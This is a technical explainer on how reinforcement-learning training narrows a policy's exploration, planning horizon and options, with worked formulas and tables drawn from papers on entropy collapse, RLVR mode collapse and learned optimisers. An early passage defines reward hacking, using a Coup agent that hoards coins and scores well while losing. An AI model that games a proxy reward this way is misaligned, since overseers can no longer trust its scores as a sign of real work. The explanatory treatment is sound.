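# How to tell when a trained policy's loss of exploration, planning horizon or options is harmful

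## What narrows when a policy is trained

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a score, and training makes the actions that led to good scores more likely. This changes the policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In modern AI, the policy is usually a neural network. A policy that has learned to score well usually does fewer different things than it did at the start. It explores less, it may take account of consequences over a shorter period, and it no longer takes some courses of action it once took. Narrowing here means any such reduction, whether or not it is harmful. Much of it is a harmless result of learning, as when a chess player stops making terrible opening moves. Some of it is harmful, but the training score can be the same in both cases.

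### A policy and its reward

In the card game Coup, players bluff about hidden roles, collect coins and eliminate each other until one is left. *CoupVisor* (2026) describes agents that learn from records of past games under two definitions of reward. The first adds up the coins gained and opponents eliminated on a move, plus a point whenever the agent's action matches the one in the record, whichever player made it. The second gives only the point for a match, and only when the player in the record went on to win.

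The designers' true objective is an agent that wins, but in most applications nobody can measure the true objective directly. Training instead maximises a proxy reward, a measurable score based here on coins and eliminations. This proxy is sensible because coins help a player win, but a policy could hoard coins, copy losing players move for move, and lose with a high score. Scoring well on the proxy reward while failing the true objective is called specification gaming, or reward hacking. In the Coup experiments, the choice of reward rather than learning algorithm decided which learned policy won. The second reward is still a proxy, because copying a winner's blunder also earns the point.

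The same vocabulary applies to language models. In the usual translation, given in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026), the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or a piece of one. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce answers from a prepared dataset, whereas reinforcement learning gives feedback on answers the model itself produced (*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, 2026). In mathematics and programming, that feedback can come from a program that checks whether each answer is correct, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model typically writes out some reasoning, its chain of thought, before it answers, and the program typically checks only the answer.

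In one round of training, roughly, the model samples a group of answers to a question, say 16, and the checker gives each a 1 or a 0. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score to get that answer's advantage. It then adjusts the network so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one become less likely. GRPO, a common algorithm for language models, works this way with some refinements. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* that in the simplest version, with 1-or-0 rewards and no average subtracted, each step amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers the model has just produced. The model in effect generates its own training set, which causes most of the problems described below.

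A policy can only be said to have narrowed relative to a reference policy. The reference may be an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), the base model before reinforcement learning, or another policy that people have already vetted.

### Three kinds of narrowing

Exploration is the most familiar loss. Petrenko and colleagues show that many standard algorithms lower policy entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over its next actions, as a side effect of training. This leaves the policy "increasingly limited in its ability to explore". When they trained the open-weight model Qwen-3-8B on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, the algorithms that lowered entropy early ended up with clearly worse test accuracy than those that kept it steady. A drop only in the last few steps made little difference, which makes sense because a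 policy that has nearly finished learning has less use for exploration.

Training can also shorten a policy's planning horizon, the number of steps over which consequences still affect its choices. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) tested a system that chose the learning rate, or the size of each training step, for another neural network. The system was judged over a window of about 100 steps, though real training runs are far longer, and it picked learning rates too small by several orders of magnitude. Large steps make a network jitter in directions where the error rises steeply, so shrinking them reduces the error at once. But small steps barely move the network along the shallow directions, where much of the long-run progress lies.

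*Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018) shows the shift as it happens. Training on very short windows lowered the learning rate from 0.001, which was close to the best value, while the error got worse. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) reports that training learned optimizers still favours short runs, because each practice run restarts from scratch and most of the computation goes to early steps that the optimizer already handles well. Starting some of them from a saved midpoint improved results on long runs.

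A policy can also lose options during training. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on graph-colouring puzzles, in which linked points must get different colours. One puzzle had six valid colourings. As training went on, the model became more accurate, and one colouring came to dominate its correct answers.

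Losing options and losing exploration overlap, but one can happen without the other. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that a model can remain uncertain about its next token, and so keep varying its wording, while its final solutions narrow to a few methods.

### How narrowing feeds itself

A policy can narrow even when the reward is correct. For example, a question might have two correct answers, X and Y, that earn the same score. If the model gets the question right half the time, and 60% of its correct attempts are X and 40% are Y, a batch of 20 attempts contains, on average, six Xs, four Ys and ten failures. Every correct attempt has the same advantage, so each gives its own answer the same push. Because X gets six pushes and Y gets four, X is slightly more common in the next batch and gets an even larger share of the pushes.

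Lochab and colleagues turn this into a formula. With $K$ attempts per batch, the expected change in the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities is

$$\eta \cdot A^{+} \cdot K \cdot \big(\pi(X) - \pi(Y)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the effective learning rate, $A^{+}$ is the advantage that all correct attempts share, and $\pi$ is the current probability of each answer. The change favours whichever answer is ahead, and it grows with the lead.

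The ten failures matter to this example. Advantage is relative to the batch average, so if every attempt were correct, every advantage would be zero and the average push would disappear. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive an equation for an idealised learner without sampling noise, in which each answer's push is its probability times its advantage. Lumping all failures together as one third option and solving that equation for the example gives the following path:

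| Share of attempts that fail | X's share of correct attempts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 10% | about 69% |
| 1% | about 83% |
| 0.1% | about 93% |

X pulls away while accuracy is improving, which is just when the training curve looks healthiest.

The loop depends on the model learning from its own samples. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) analyzes a toy case with two rewarded actions and finds that the basic reinforcement-learning update scales each action's change by that action's current probability. Training on a fixed set of examples does not apply this scaling.

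The strength of the average push depends on the algorithm, and theorists disagree about GRPO. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) predicts a winner-takes-all collapse for STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct reasoning. It predicts that the favoured answers even out under DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For GRPO, it finds no average push between correct answers. Lochab and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they model an update differently. In their model, training adjusts raw scores that a formula then converts into probabilities, and each answer's update is multiplied by its current probability. In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's model, equally rewarded answers grow by the same percentage, so their ratio stays the same. A real language model fits neither model exactly, because all its answers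 share the same parameters.

The dispute matters less in practice than it might seem, because chance pushes a policy towards one of several equally likely correct outputs anyway. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares the effect of finite batches to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in a small population. Lochab and colleagues ran GRPO on a toy policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct and equally likely at the start. In all five runs, the policy collapsed towards a single correct output. The choice was arbitrary, with one output favoured in three runs and each of the other two in one. When the three started with probabilities in the ratio 4:2:1, the policy collapsed towards the most likely one every time.

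A lost option is hard to recover. An answer with a probability of 0.1% has about a 1.6% chance of appearing in a batch of 16 samples, and training cannot reinforce an answer that never appears. The lost option may be the best one. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves, for one update rule, that a learner trained on its own samples has a nonzero chance of choosing suboptimal actions forever.

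Reinforcement learning does not always cause collapse, although Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under the standard objective. Wang and colleagues found that Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action instead of reinforcing sampled answers directly, preserved several correct routes when it received feedback on each step.

### Which systems count

The systems at issue are learned optimising policies, which are trained policies that act as if they weigh options against a goal. Examples include a Go program that combines a trained network with explicit look-ahead search, and a language-model agent that uses software tools to work through a long task. Another example is the kind of learned optimiser that Huang and colleagues study, a small neural network that replaces a hand-written rule in deciding how to update a second network at each step.

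Only the Go program obviously searches. It is hard to tell whether a language model does anything like search internally, but the tests for harmful narrowing do not depend on the answer because they measure behaviour. They check which actions the policy samples, whether distant consequences change what it does, and how it responds when its usual route is closed. Losing the only workable fallback is a problem whether or not the policy ever searched.

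### Why the training score cannot settle it

The RLVR score for a question is the total probability that the policy puts on correct answers. Lochab and colleagues prove that a policy that has collapsed onto one correct answer therefore gets the maximum score, as does a policy that spreads its probability evenly over all the correct answers. The two policies perform differently if circumstances change. If there are four correct answers and one stops working, the even policy fails a quarter of the time. The collapsed policy fails every time if that was the answer it gives, and is unaffected otherwise.

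Wang and colleagues observed this in a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network behind language models, trained to find paths between points in a random 100-point network. Training accuracy reached 100% and stayed there, but the number of distinct correct paths in 100 attempts kept falling until the model produced only one path for each pair of points. As that variety ran out, further training lowered accuracy on pairs the model had never seen. A penalty for straying from the starting model preserved more paths but lowered training accuracy somewhat. A small model on an artificial task is weak evidence of how large the effect is elsewhere, but the result shows that a policy can get worse on unseen problems while its training accuracy stays perfect.

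The score also has any flaws the reward has. If the reward counts coins, a Coup player that hoards them will score well even if it loses the game. Similarly, a learning rate tuned over 100 steps will score well over 100 steps even if it does poorly in a longer run.

Judging whether narrowing is harmful requires evidence beyond the training score. Narrowing is harmful when its drawbacks outweigh its benefits under the true objective, in the situations the policy will face. The first thing to measure is exploration during training, followed by the options the policy has stopped taking and then how far ahead it plans. A bad result on any of these can come from a flawed reward or from a failure to learn from a good one. These problems need different fixes, so the next step is to tell them apart. Models that reason in text need a separate test, because a shorter chain of thought may be more efficient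 or may skip necessary steps. The last step is to monitor the agent once it is deployed, when its tasks may have no answer key.

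## When less exploration or a shorter horizon is the right choice

Weighing what narrowing loses under the true objective against what it saves requires putting both in the same units. Let $V(s)$ be the value a policy achieves under the true objective in situation $s$, before running costs. Let $C$ be its average running cost, which may include computation, paid tests, delay and failed experiments. If situation $s$ makes up a share $d(s)$ of what the policy will face in use, narrowing from the reference policy to the new one is harmful when

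$$\sum_s d(s)\,\big[V_{\text{ref}}(s) - V_{\text{new}}(s)\big] \;>\; C_{\text{ref}} - C_{\text{new}}$$

The shares measure how often each situation, including rare ones, occurs in deployment rather than in the training set. Suppose a narrowed agent saves 0.01 per task but fails on one task in every 1,000 that the reference policy would have handled, and each failure loses 50 in the same units. The average loss is 0.05 per task, five times the saving. A test on 100 random tasks would show only the saving about 90% of the time. Testers therefore need to seek out rare situations and weight each one by how often it occurs in deployment.

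The reference policy is only a baseline. It may explore too much, in which case a narrower policy is better.

### The same narrowing can suit one use and harm another

Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, compare agents that give up some reward to gather information before they make a decision. In their diagnosis task, a patient has one of four conditions. The agent can run either of two tests any number of times. Each test is 80% accurate and reduces the reward by 1. A correct diagnosis adds 10 to the reward and a wrong one subtracts 50.

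Three of the agents search equally far ahead but value information differently. The first plans for reward alone, runs 5.9 tests on average and is right 89.2% of the time. The second adds a modest bonus for reducing its uncertainty, runs 9.7 tests and is right 97.1% of the time. The third has a bonus 100 times as large, runs 13.2 tests and is right 99.3% of the time.

Going from 13.2 tests to 9.7 saves 3.5 in test fees. Accuracy falls by 2.2 percentage points, and each extra error costs 60 (the 10 not earned plus the 50 lost), so the loss is about 1.3. That narrowing is worthwhile. Going on to 5.9 tests saves another 3.8 but loses about 4.7, so it is harmful. If the three agents behave the same way but the penalty for a wrong diagnosis changes, so does the verdict:

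| Penalty for a wrong diagnosis | Loss from cutting 13.2 tests to 9.7 (saves 3.5) | Loss from cutting 9.7 tests to 5.9 (saves 3.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.7: worthwhile | 2.4: worthwhile |
| 50 | 1.3: worthwhile | 4.7: harmful |
| 200 | 4.6: harmful | 16.6: harmful |

The agents are identical across the rows. A policy that has learned to test less may suit a cheap first screening but not a final diagnosis, which is one reason to keep several checkpoints for different uses. We also can't judge whether a policy has narrowed too much until someone specifies what it will be used for and how bad a mistake would be.

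### One untried option

A smaller example shows how the value of exploring depends on the time left to benefit from it. An agent plays $N$ rounds. A known option gives a reward of 0.6 every time. An untried option has a fixed reward, which is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7, so a single try reveals it.

The first try pays 0.3 on average instead of 0.6, a cost of 0.3. In each of the $N-1$ later rounds, there is a 30% chance that the agent now earns 1 instead of 0.6, which is worth 0.12 on average. If the new option turns out to be worthless, the agent goes back to the old one and loses nothing more. Trying the option once therefore changes the expected total by

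$$0.12\,(N-1) - 0.3$$

The gain from exploring is −0.06 with three rounds, so a policy that never explores is right. The gain is +0.06 with four rounds and +11.58 with 100.

Exploration's average benefit comes from a minority of runs, so exploration often looks wasteful in a small sample. Over 100 rounds, seven in ten agents that try the new option end up 0.6 worse off, and the other three end up 40 better off. If someone compared the policies in three independent runs, exploration would lose all three about a third of the time.

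Current behaviour is also not enough to tell whether a loss of exploration is harmful. Suppose one agent tried the second option, found that it yields 0 and never chose it again, while another agent never tried it. From then on, both behave identically and have the same policy entropy. The first agent has lost nothing by abandoning the option, but in a long game the second has given up 11.58 in expected reward by never trying it.

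The agent's planning horizon can produce the same failure. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms multiply a reward's weight by a discount factor, $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. The weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is the effective horizon. It is 10 steps when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 100 steps when $\gamma$ is 0.99. Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count, because the weights shrink gradually. When $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward 10 steps away has 35% of its full weight.

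If the game has no fixed end and the agent discounts later rounds, those rounds have a total weight of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Trying the new option is worthwhile when $0.12\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ exceeds 0.3, or when $\gamma$ is above about 0.714. The effective horizon at that point is 3.5 steps, which matches the break-even between three and four rounds. An agent that plans with a discount factor of 0.7 never tries the option, even if it plays 100 rounds. Its short horizon causes the loss of exploration, so an evaluator who finds such a loss should also check how far ahead the policy plans.

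Exploration disappears abruptly here as the horizon shortens. When the effective horizon is cut from 100 steps to 5, the best policy is still to try the option once, but at 3 steps it doesn't explore at all.

### Why a shorter horizon can improve decisions

The agent in that example knew the odds exactly, but most agents have to estimate the results of their actions. An agent with poor estimates may do better by ignoring the distant future. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) explain why in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*.

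In their setting, an agent has a model of its environment, which is a table of the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each next state. The agent estimates this table from $n$ observations of every state-action pair and then plans as if the table were correct. The problem itself fixes one discount factor, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, for scoring the result. The agent may plan with a lower one, $\gamma$. The planning loss is the largest shortfall, over all starting states, between the agent's policy and the best possible policy, with both scored in the real environment at $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this loss is no more than

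$$R_{\max}\,(H_{\text{eval}}-H) \;+\; 2R_{\max}H^2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2SAM/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon the agent plans with, and $H_{\text{eval}} = 1/(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})$ is the one used for scoring. $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward on one step, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $M$ is the number of policies that are optimal at the planning discount factor for at least one set of transition probabilities. The result assumes that the agent knows the rewards and that they are never negative, so only the transition probabilities are uncertain.

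The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards. It equals $R_{\max}$ times the difference between the two effective horizons, and is zero when the agent plans with the full horizon. The second term is the loss from errors in the model, which grows with the horizon. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, explain that these errors accumulate along a planned path. A longer horizon also increases the number of policies the planner could choose, and with little data some bad policy is likely to look good by chance. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the result as a plan optimised to exploit mistakes in the model.

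The table below shows the trade-off by applying the formula, at 95% confidence, to a problem with ten states, two actions, a maximum reward of 1, a scoring discount factor of 0.99 and 200,000 observations per state-action pair. The number of eligible policies is estimated using a rough fit by Arumugam and colleagues.

| Planning discount factor | Effective horizon | Ignored rewards | Model errors | Bound on loss |
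|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | under 0.1 | 99 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 90 | 1 | 91 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 80 | 4 | 84 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0 | 98 | 98 |

The bound is lowest at an effective horizon of 50 steps, half the true horizon. More data would reduce the values in the model-error column and make the best horizon longer.

The formula's bound is too loose for setting a horizon in practice. Even with 200,000 observations of everything, it guarantees only that the loss is at most 75, when the largest possible loss in this problem is 100. Arumugam and colleagues found that the bound shows the expected U-shape only over a narrow range of sample sizes, but the U-shape is much more robust in actual planning.

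Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random problems of the same size, with data sets of 5 to 50 short trajectories. They evaluated policies with a discount factor of 0.99, but the best discount factor for planning averaged below 0.7, an effective horizon of about three steps. The best planning discount factor rose as the agent got more data. They found the same pattern in RockSample, a simulated task in which a rover decides which rocks to collect. The simulator was accurate, but the agent could sample only a limited number of possible futures before each move. The agent always earned the most reward with an intermediate search depth, and the best depth increased as the number of samples went from 5,000 to 100,000.

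Their experiments also show that tuning a horizon by its training score can be misleading. Longer horizons always looked better on the estimated model, but in the real environment performance improved and then got worse as the horizon grew. They came close to the best result at every data size by using cross-validation, planning on part of the data and scoring the plan on the rest. However, a small validation set can make a short-sighted policy look better than it is.

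### When little depends on the distant future

A short horizon can also be harmless because looking further ahead would not change the decision. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, studied what limits the loss from a short horizon when the agent's model is accurate. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, use two such properties in their analysis: how much the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state, and how much the values of the best and worst states differ. If either is zero, an agent that considers only the next reward loses nothing. For example, a recommendation system can treat each recommendation separately if today's recommendation has no effect on what the user will want tomorrow, but this design is short-sighted if there is an effect.

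Any problem with finitely many states and actions also has a discount factor above which the best policy stops changing. Lefebvre and Durand call it the Blackwell discount factor. In the example of the untried option, it is about 0.714. Lowering the discount factor does no harm as long as it stays above that value, at least when the agent's model is accurate. But finding that value requires already knowing a good deal about the problem.

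*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this idea to language models that reason in text. The method discounts the reward for a correct answer according to the number of reasoning tokens before it, so earlier correct answers earn more. On the MINERVA mathematics benchmark, average length fell from 554 tokens to 318, while single-attempt accuracy went from 28.5% to 29.9%. By the standard of harm, this is an efficiency gain, because the model used about 43% fewer tokens without losing accuracy. But single-attempt accuracy doesn't measure whether the model lost alternative solutions, so the result supports the shorter reasoning only for uses where one answer is enough.

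### Discounting as regularisation, and where it fails

Regularisation is any method that stops a learner from fitting the noise in its data, usually by pushing it towards simpler or less extreme answers. A lower discount factor works this way even in algorithms that never build a model of their environment. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, proved it for temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of each state by repeatedly moving it towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Lowering the discount factor from $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ to $\gamma$ produces exactly the same sequence of estimates as keeping $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, rescaling the rewards and the learning rate, and adding the penalty

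$$\lambda\,\hat V(s)^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{2\gamma}$$

where $\hat V(s)$ is the estimated value of the state. The penalty discourages large estimates, including the ones that are large only by chance. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 gives a penalty weight of 0.05, and lowering it to 0.5 gives 0.49.

In experiments on small random grid worlds, Amit and colleagues found that the lower discount factor helped most when data was scarce, when the data covered the states evenly, and when the agent moved slowly between parts of the environment. Even coverage matters because, in the formula, the penalty applies each time the learner visits a state, so rarely visited states get little regularisation and unvisited states get none.

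Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem in planning. In *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization*, they proved that planning with a lower discount factor gives the same policy as keeping the original factor and adding to the model some probability of jumping to a state drawn from a fixed distribution. Because that distribution doesn't depend on what the agent does, the jumps add the same amount to the value of every action and don't change which action is best. They only reduce the weight of the consequences that do depend on the action. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 is equivalent to keeping it at 0.99 and adding a one-in-eleven chance, on every step, that the agent's action has no effect on the next state.

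The mixture has the same proportions everywhere, regardless of how much the agent knows. In this example, an action the agent has observed 10 times gets the equivalent of one imaginary observation, and one it has observed 1,000 times gets 100. In their follow-up, *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024) describe this as stronger regularisation where there is more data. An agent needs nearly the opposite, because estimates based on few observations are less reliable.

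These results matter for rare situations, which usually have little data. A lower discount factor corrects bad estimates least in these situations, but it still makes the agent ignore delayed consequences. A better average score might come entirely from common situations, so it does not show that the shorter horizon is safe in rare ones.

Methods other than shortening the horizon can also protect against bad estimates. Amit and colleagues found that a penalty on the size of the learner's parameters did about as well as a shorter horizon in small problems where the learner stores a separate value for each state. Arumugam and colleagues kept the full horizon but planned on the assumption that the agent would sometimes act at random, which makes it harder to tailor a plan to errors in the model. Their results were much like those from lowering the discount factor. If someone defends a short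 horizon as protection against noise, it is fair to ask whether one of these methods would protect as well without discarding the later rewards.

### Short-horizon bias in learned optimisers

Noisy estimates do not justify every short horizon. Wu and colleagues deliberately gave their system enough computation to optimise its 100-step score well, but it still chose learning rates that were too small by orders of magnitude because of the score itself. In terms of the planning bound, the short horizon had little estimation error to reduce, so the remaining error came from ignoring later steps.

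Planning one step ahead did much worse than planning for the whole run in a test on an artificial problem, a noisy, bowl-shaped error surface with 1,000 dimensions. A learning-rate schedule tuned for all 250 steps ended with an error of 4.25. A schedule that always made the best choice for the next step ended at 63.86, which was worse than the 42.19 from a well-chosen constant learning rate. The full-run schedule kept the learning rate high for about the first 50 steps, although this brought little visible benefit along the steepest directions, and only then started to lower it.

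The gap was larger on a real network that learned to recognise handwritten digits. After 20,000 steps, the schedule tuned over 100 steps had a training error more than 1,000 times that of the schedule tuned over 20,000 steps. The number of digits the networks got wrong differed less. The short-horizon schedules were ahead early in training, so anyone comparing the schedules in the first few hundred steps would have picked the wrong one.

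In Wu and colleagues' artificial problem, the short-horizon bias disappears if there is no noise or if the loss surface curves equally in every direction, because choosing the best next step is then optimal over the whole run. Most neural-network training has both noise and uneven curvature, so the bias remains. The bias also doesn't matter in few-shot learning, where a model adapts to a new task from a handful of examples, because the real run is as short as the one used for tuning.

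Removing the noise from the tuning window did not work. When the system looked ahead using a single batch of data, it chose learning rates so large that training became unstable.

A longer window also has a drawback, which Huang and colleagues address in their 2026 work on learned optimisers. Early in its own training, a learned optimiser makes many small mistakes, which compound over a long practice run until the run diverges. The training signal from the late steps is then large and noisy. Short practice runs reduce this estimation error, but they leave the optimiser untrained on the late steps where it fails.

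The method therefore starts some practice runs from a saved state, where an earlier run reached its lowest error before stalling or getting worse. Frequent restarts alone made training unstable, so the method adds a standard hand-designed optimiser as a guide. At first, this optimiser makes all the updates, and the learned one is trained to imitate their direction and size. Control then shifts gradually to the learned optimiser, which by the end is trained only on how well it reduces the error.

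Huang and colleagues trained each of these optimisers on four tiny image-recognition tasks in less than seven hours on one H100 chip, then used them to train much larger networks. The best version beat two strong hand-designed optimisers, AdamW and Muon, on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon did better on a model with 1.3 billion. The short horizon was therefore at least partly an avoidable limitation of the training method, although avoiding it required extra techniques to keep training stable.

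### A lower discount factor can reduce information gathering

Cooper and Velasquez also tested directly whether shortening the horizon reduces exploration. They ran their agents at several discount factors on the diagnosis task and two others. In the bandit task, one of four options gives a reward of 10 and the rest give 1. The agent can make an inspection that is 80% accurate, which subtracts 0.5 from its reward. In the Tiger task, one of two doors hides a tiger. Opening the safe door earns 10 and opening the other loses 100. The agent can listen first, which subtracts 1. Each figure below averages 500 episodes, and the reward is the undiscounted total after deductions for gathering information.

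| Task and agent | Observations at 0.99 | Observations at 0.90 | Success at 0.99 → 0.90 | Reward at 0.99 → 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, with information bonus | 4.95 | 2.06 | 85.6% → 59.2% | 6.23 → 5.30 |
| Bandit, reward only | 2.38 | 2.11 | 63.6% → 64.0% | 5.53 → 5.70 |
| Diagnosis, with information bonus | 9.88 | 5.82 | 97.2% → 86.4% | −1.56 → −3.98 |
| Diagnosis, reward only | 5.77 | 5.88 | 90.2% → 88.0% | −1.65 → −3.08 |
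| Tiger, with information bonus | 4.38 | 4.10 | 99.2% → 99.4% | 4.74 → 5.24 |
| Tiger, reward only | 4.12 | 2.75 | 99.8% → 99.0% | 5.66 → 6.15 |

In the bandit and diagnosis tasks, the agents with an information bonus still gathered information at 0.90, but much less than at 0.99. They also earned less, even after counting the fees they saved, so this reduction was harmful. In the Tiger task, the reward-only agent listened a third less and earned slightly more, although a difference that small could easily be chance. The number of observations fell in both cases, so only comparing the value of those observations with their cost distinguishes the two.

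These agents had an exact model of their task, so there were no estimation errors for a shorter horizon to protect against. This helps explain why the result differs from Lefebvre and Durand's conclusion that shorter horizons may be especially useful when an agent cannot see the full state of its environment, since their argument concerns agents that plan with an approximate model.

The drop probably has more to do with the delay that each extra observation adds than with the explanation Cooper and Velasquez give, which is that discounting made the effective horizon shorter than the number of observations the agent needed. A short horizon cannot fully explain the drop, because most of it had already happened at a discount factor of 0.95, where the effective horizon is 20 steps, and the diagnosis agent needed only about ten tests. Each extra observation postpones the final payoff by a step.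 For a payoff of 10, this reduces its value by 0.1 at a discount factor of 0.99, 0.5 at 0.95 and 1 at 0.90. In the bandit task, where the inspection fee is 0.5, moving from 0.99 to 0.95 therefore raises the total loss from an inspection from about 0.6 to about 1.

Raising the discount factor hardly changed how much the reward-only agents observed in the bandit and diagnosis tasks, because they searched only two or three steps ahead whatever its value. A system's discount factor is therefore not a reliable measure of how far ahead its policy plans.

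## Measuring the loss of exploration during training

In the diagnosis task, the number of tests an agent runs measures its exploration. There is no such simple count for a language model, because it explores by sampling different words, and most differences in wording don't matter. The usual substitute is policy entropy, which training software can compute from the model's token probabilities.

### Computing policy entropy

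At a given point $s$ in the text, the entropy of a policy $\pi$ is

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

where the sum covers every possible next token $a$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If there are four possible tokens and each has a probability of 25%, the entropy is $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats. If one token has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17 nats. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of equally likely options, which is 4.0 in the even case and 1.2 in the lopsided one.

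The policy entropy shown on a training dashboard is usually an average over all the tokens in a batch of sampled answers, which is how *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it for a whole model. This average mixes very different tokens. Petrenko and colleagues found that 30–40% of tokens, many of them formatting or programming syntax, had a probability so close to 1 that ordinary arithmetic rounded the difference to zero. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found higher entropy at words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however", and at points where the model checks or corrects its own work.

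A small drop in average entropy can hide a large drop at the few tokens where the policy has several plausible options. Suppose the average falls from 0.188 to 0.070 nats over 250 steps. If nine in ten tokens have zero entropy throughout, the average for the remaining tenth falls from 1.88 to 0.70 nats, and their effective number of options falls from 6.6 to 2.0.

Even that fall in entropy could come from more settled wording rather than less exploration. To tell the two apart, it helps to log the entropy of the most uncertain tenth of tokens separately and count the agent's distinct actions, such as the different search queries or tools it tries across repeated attempts at the same task. If the entropy falls and the agent also repeats the same few searches, it is exploring less.

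The measurements should use the same prompts and sampling settings each time. Otherwise, a change in the mix of tasks can look like a change in the policy. Some prompts should come from outside the training domain, because *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that entropy falls faster on prompts inside that domain than on prompts outside it. The same study found that models with more severe entropy collapse were worse calibrated, meaning their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. Poor calibration could be harmful even if accuracy doesn't fall, for example when a system uses the model's confidence to decide which answers a person should check.

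### Why training lowers entropy

When an update raises the probability of a token that is already likely, the distribution becomes more lopsided, whereas raising an unlikely one evens it out. Petrenko and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the expected change in entropy from one update is proportional to

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\pi(a)\,A(a)\,\big(\ln \pi(a) - \overline{\ln \pi}\big)\Big]$$

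where $A(a)$ is the token's advantage and $\overline{\ln \pi}$ is the average log-probability. Entropy falls when the likelier tokens tend to have the higher advantages. This is common because a pretrained model often favours good answers before reinforcement learning begins.

If a policy gives the right answer 80% of the time and one wrong answer the other 20%, its entropy is 0.50 nats. Training that raises the right answer's probability to 90% lowers the entropy to 0.33. But if the right answer starts at 20%, entropy rises to 0.69 when the two answers are equally likely, then falls. A rise in entropy can therefore mean that the policy is unlearning a mistake.

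Hao and colleagues sort individual updates into four cases. A token counts as likely here if its probability is above $e^{-H(s)}$, which is 25% in the example with four equally probable tokens.

| | Token in a correct answer | Token in a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Likely token | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Unlikely token | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

They also found that entropy collapsed quickly in models trained on only the correct answers and stayed high in models trained on only the wrong ones.

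Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a curve that links entropy to performance during training:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here $R$ is the score, $H$ is the policy entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for a given model and dataset. As entropy falls, the score rises towards a ceiling of $b - a$, which it reaches when entropy is zero. The remaining gain is $a(e^H - 1)$. In the example log, this shrinks from $0.21a$ to $0.07a$, so the run has used about two-thirds of the gain that was left.

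The curve is useful for forecasting when a run will stall, but it doesn't show that a model must lose entropy to improve. It describes training without entropy control, and a different algorithm may reach a higher score at the same entropy. Cui and colleagues themselves propose ways to slow the fall in entropy. Hao and colleagues criticise Cui and colleagues' estimate of how much entropy changes at each step. In tests on three models, the estimate's rank correlation with the actual change was between 0.04 and 0.08, compared with 0.61 to 0.72 for Hao and colleagues' own estimate. This criticism doesn't directly concern the fitted curve.

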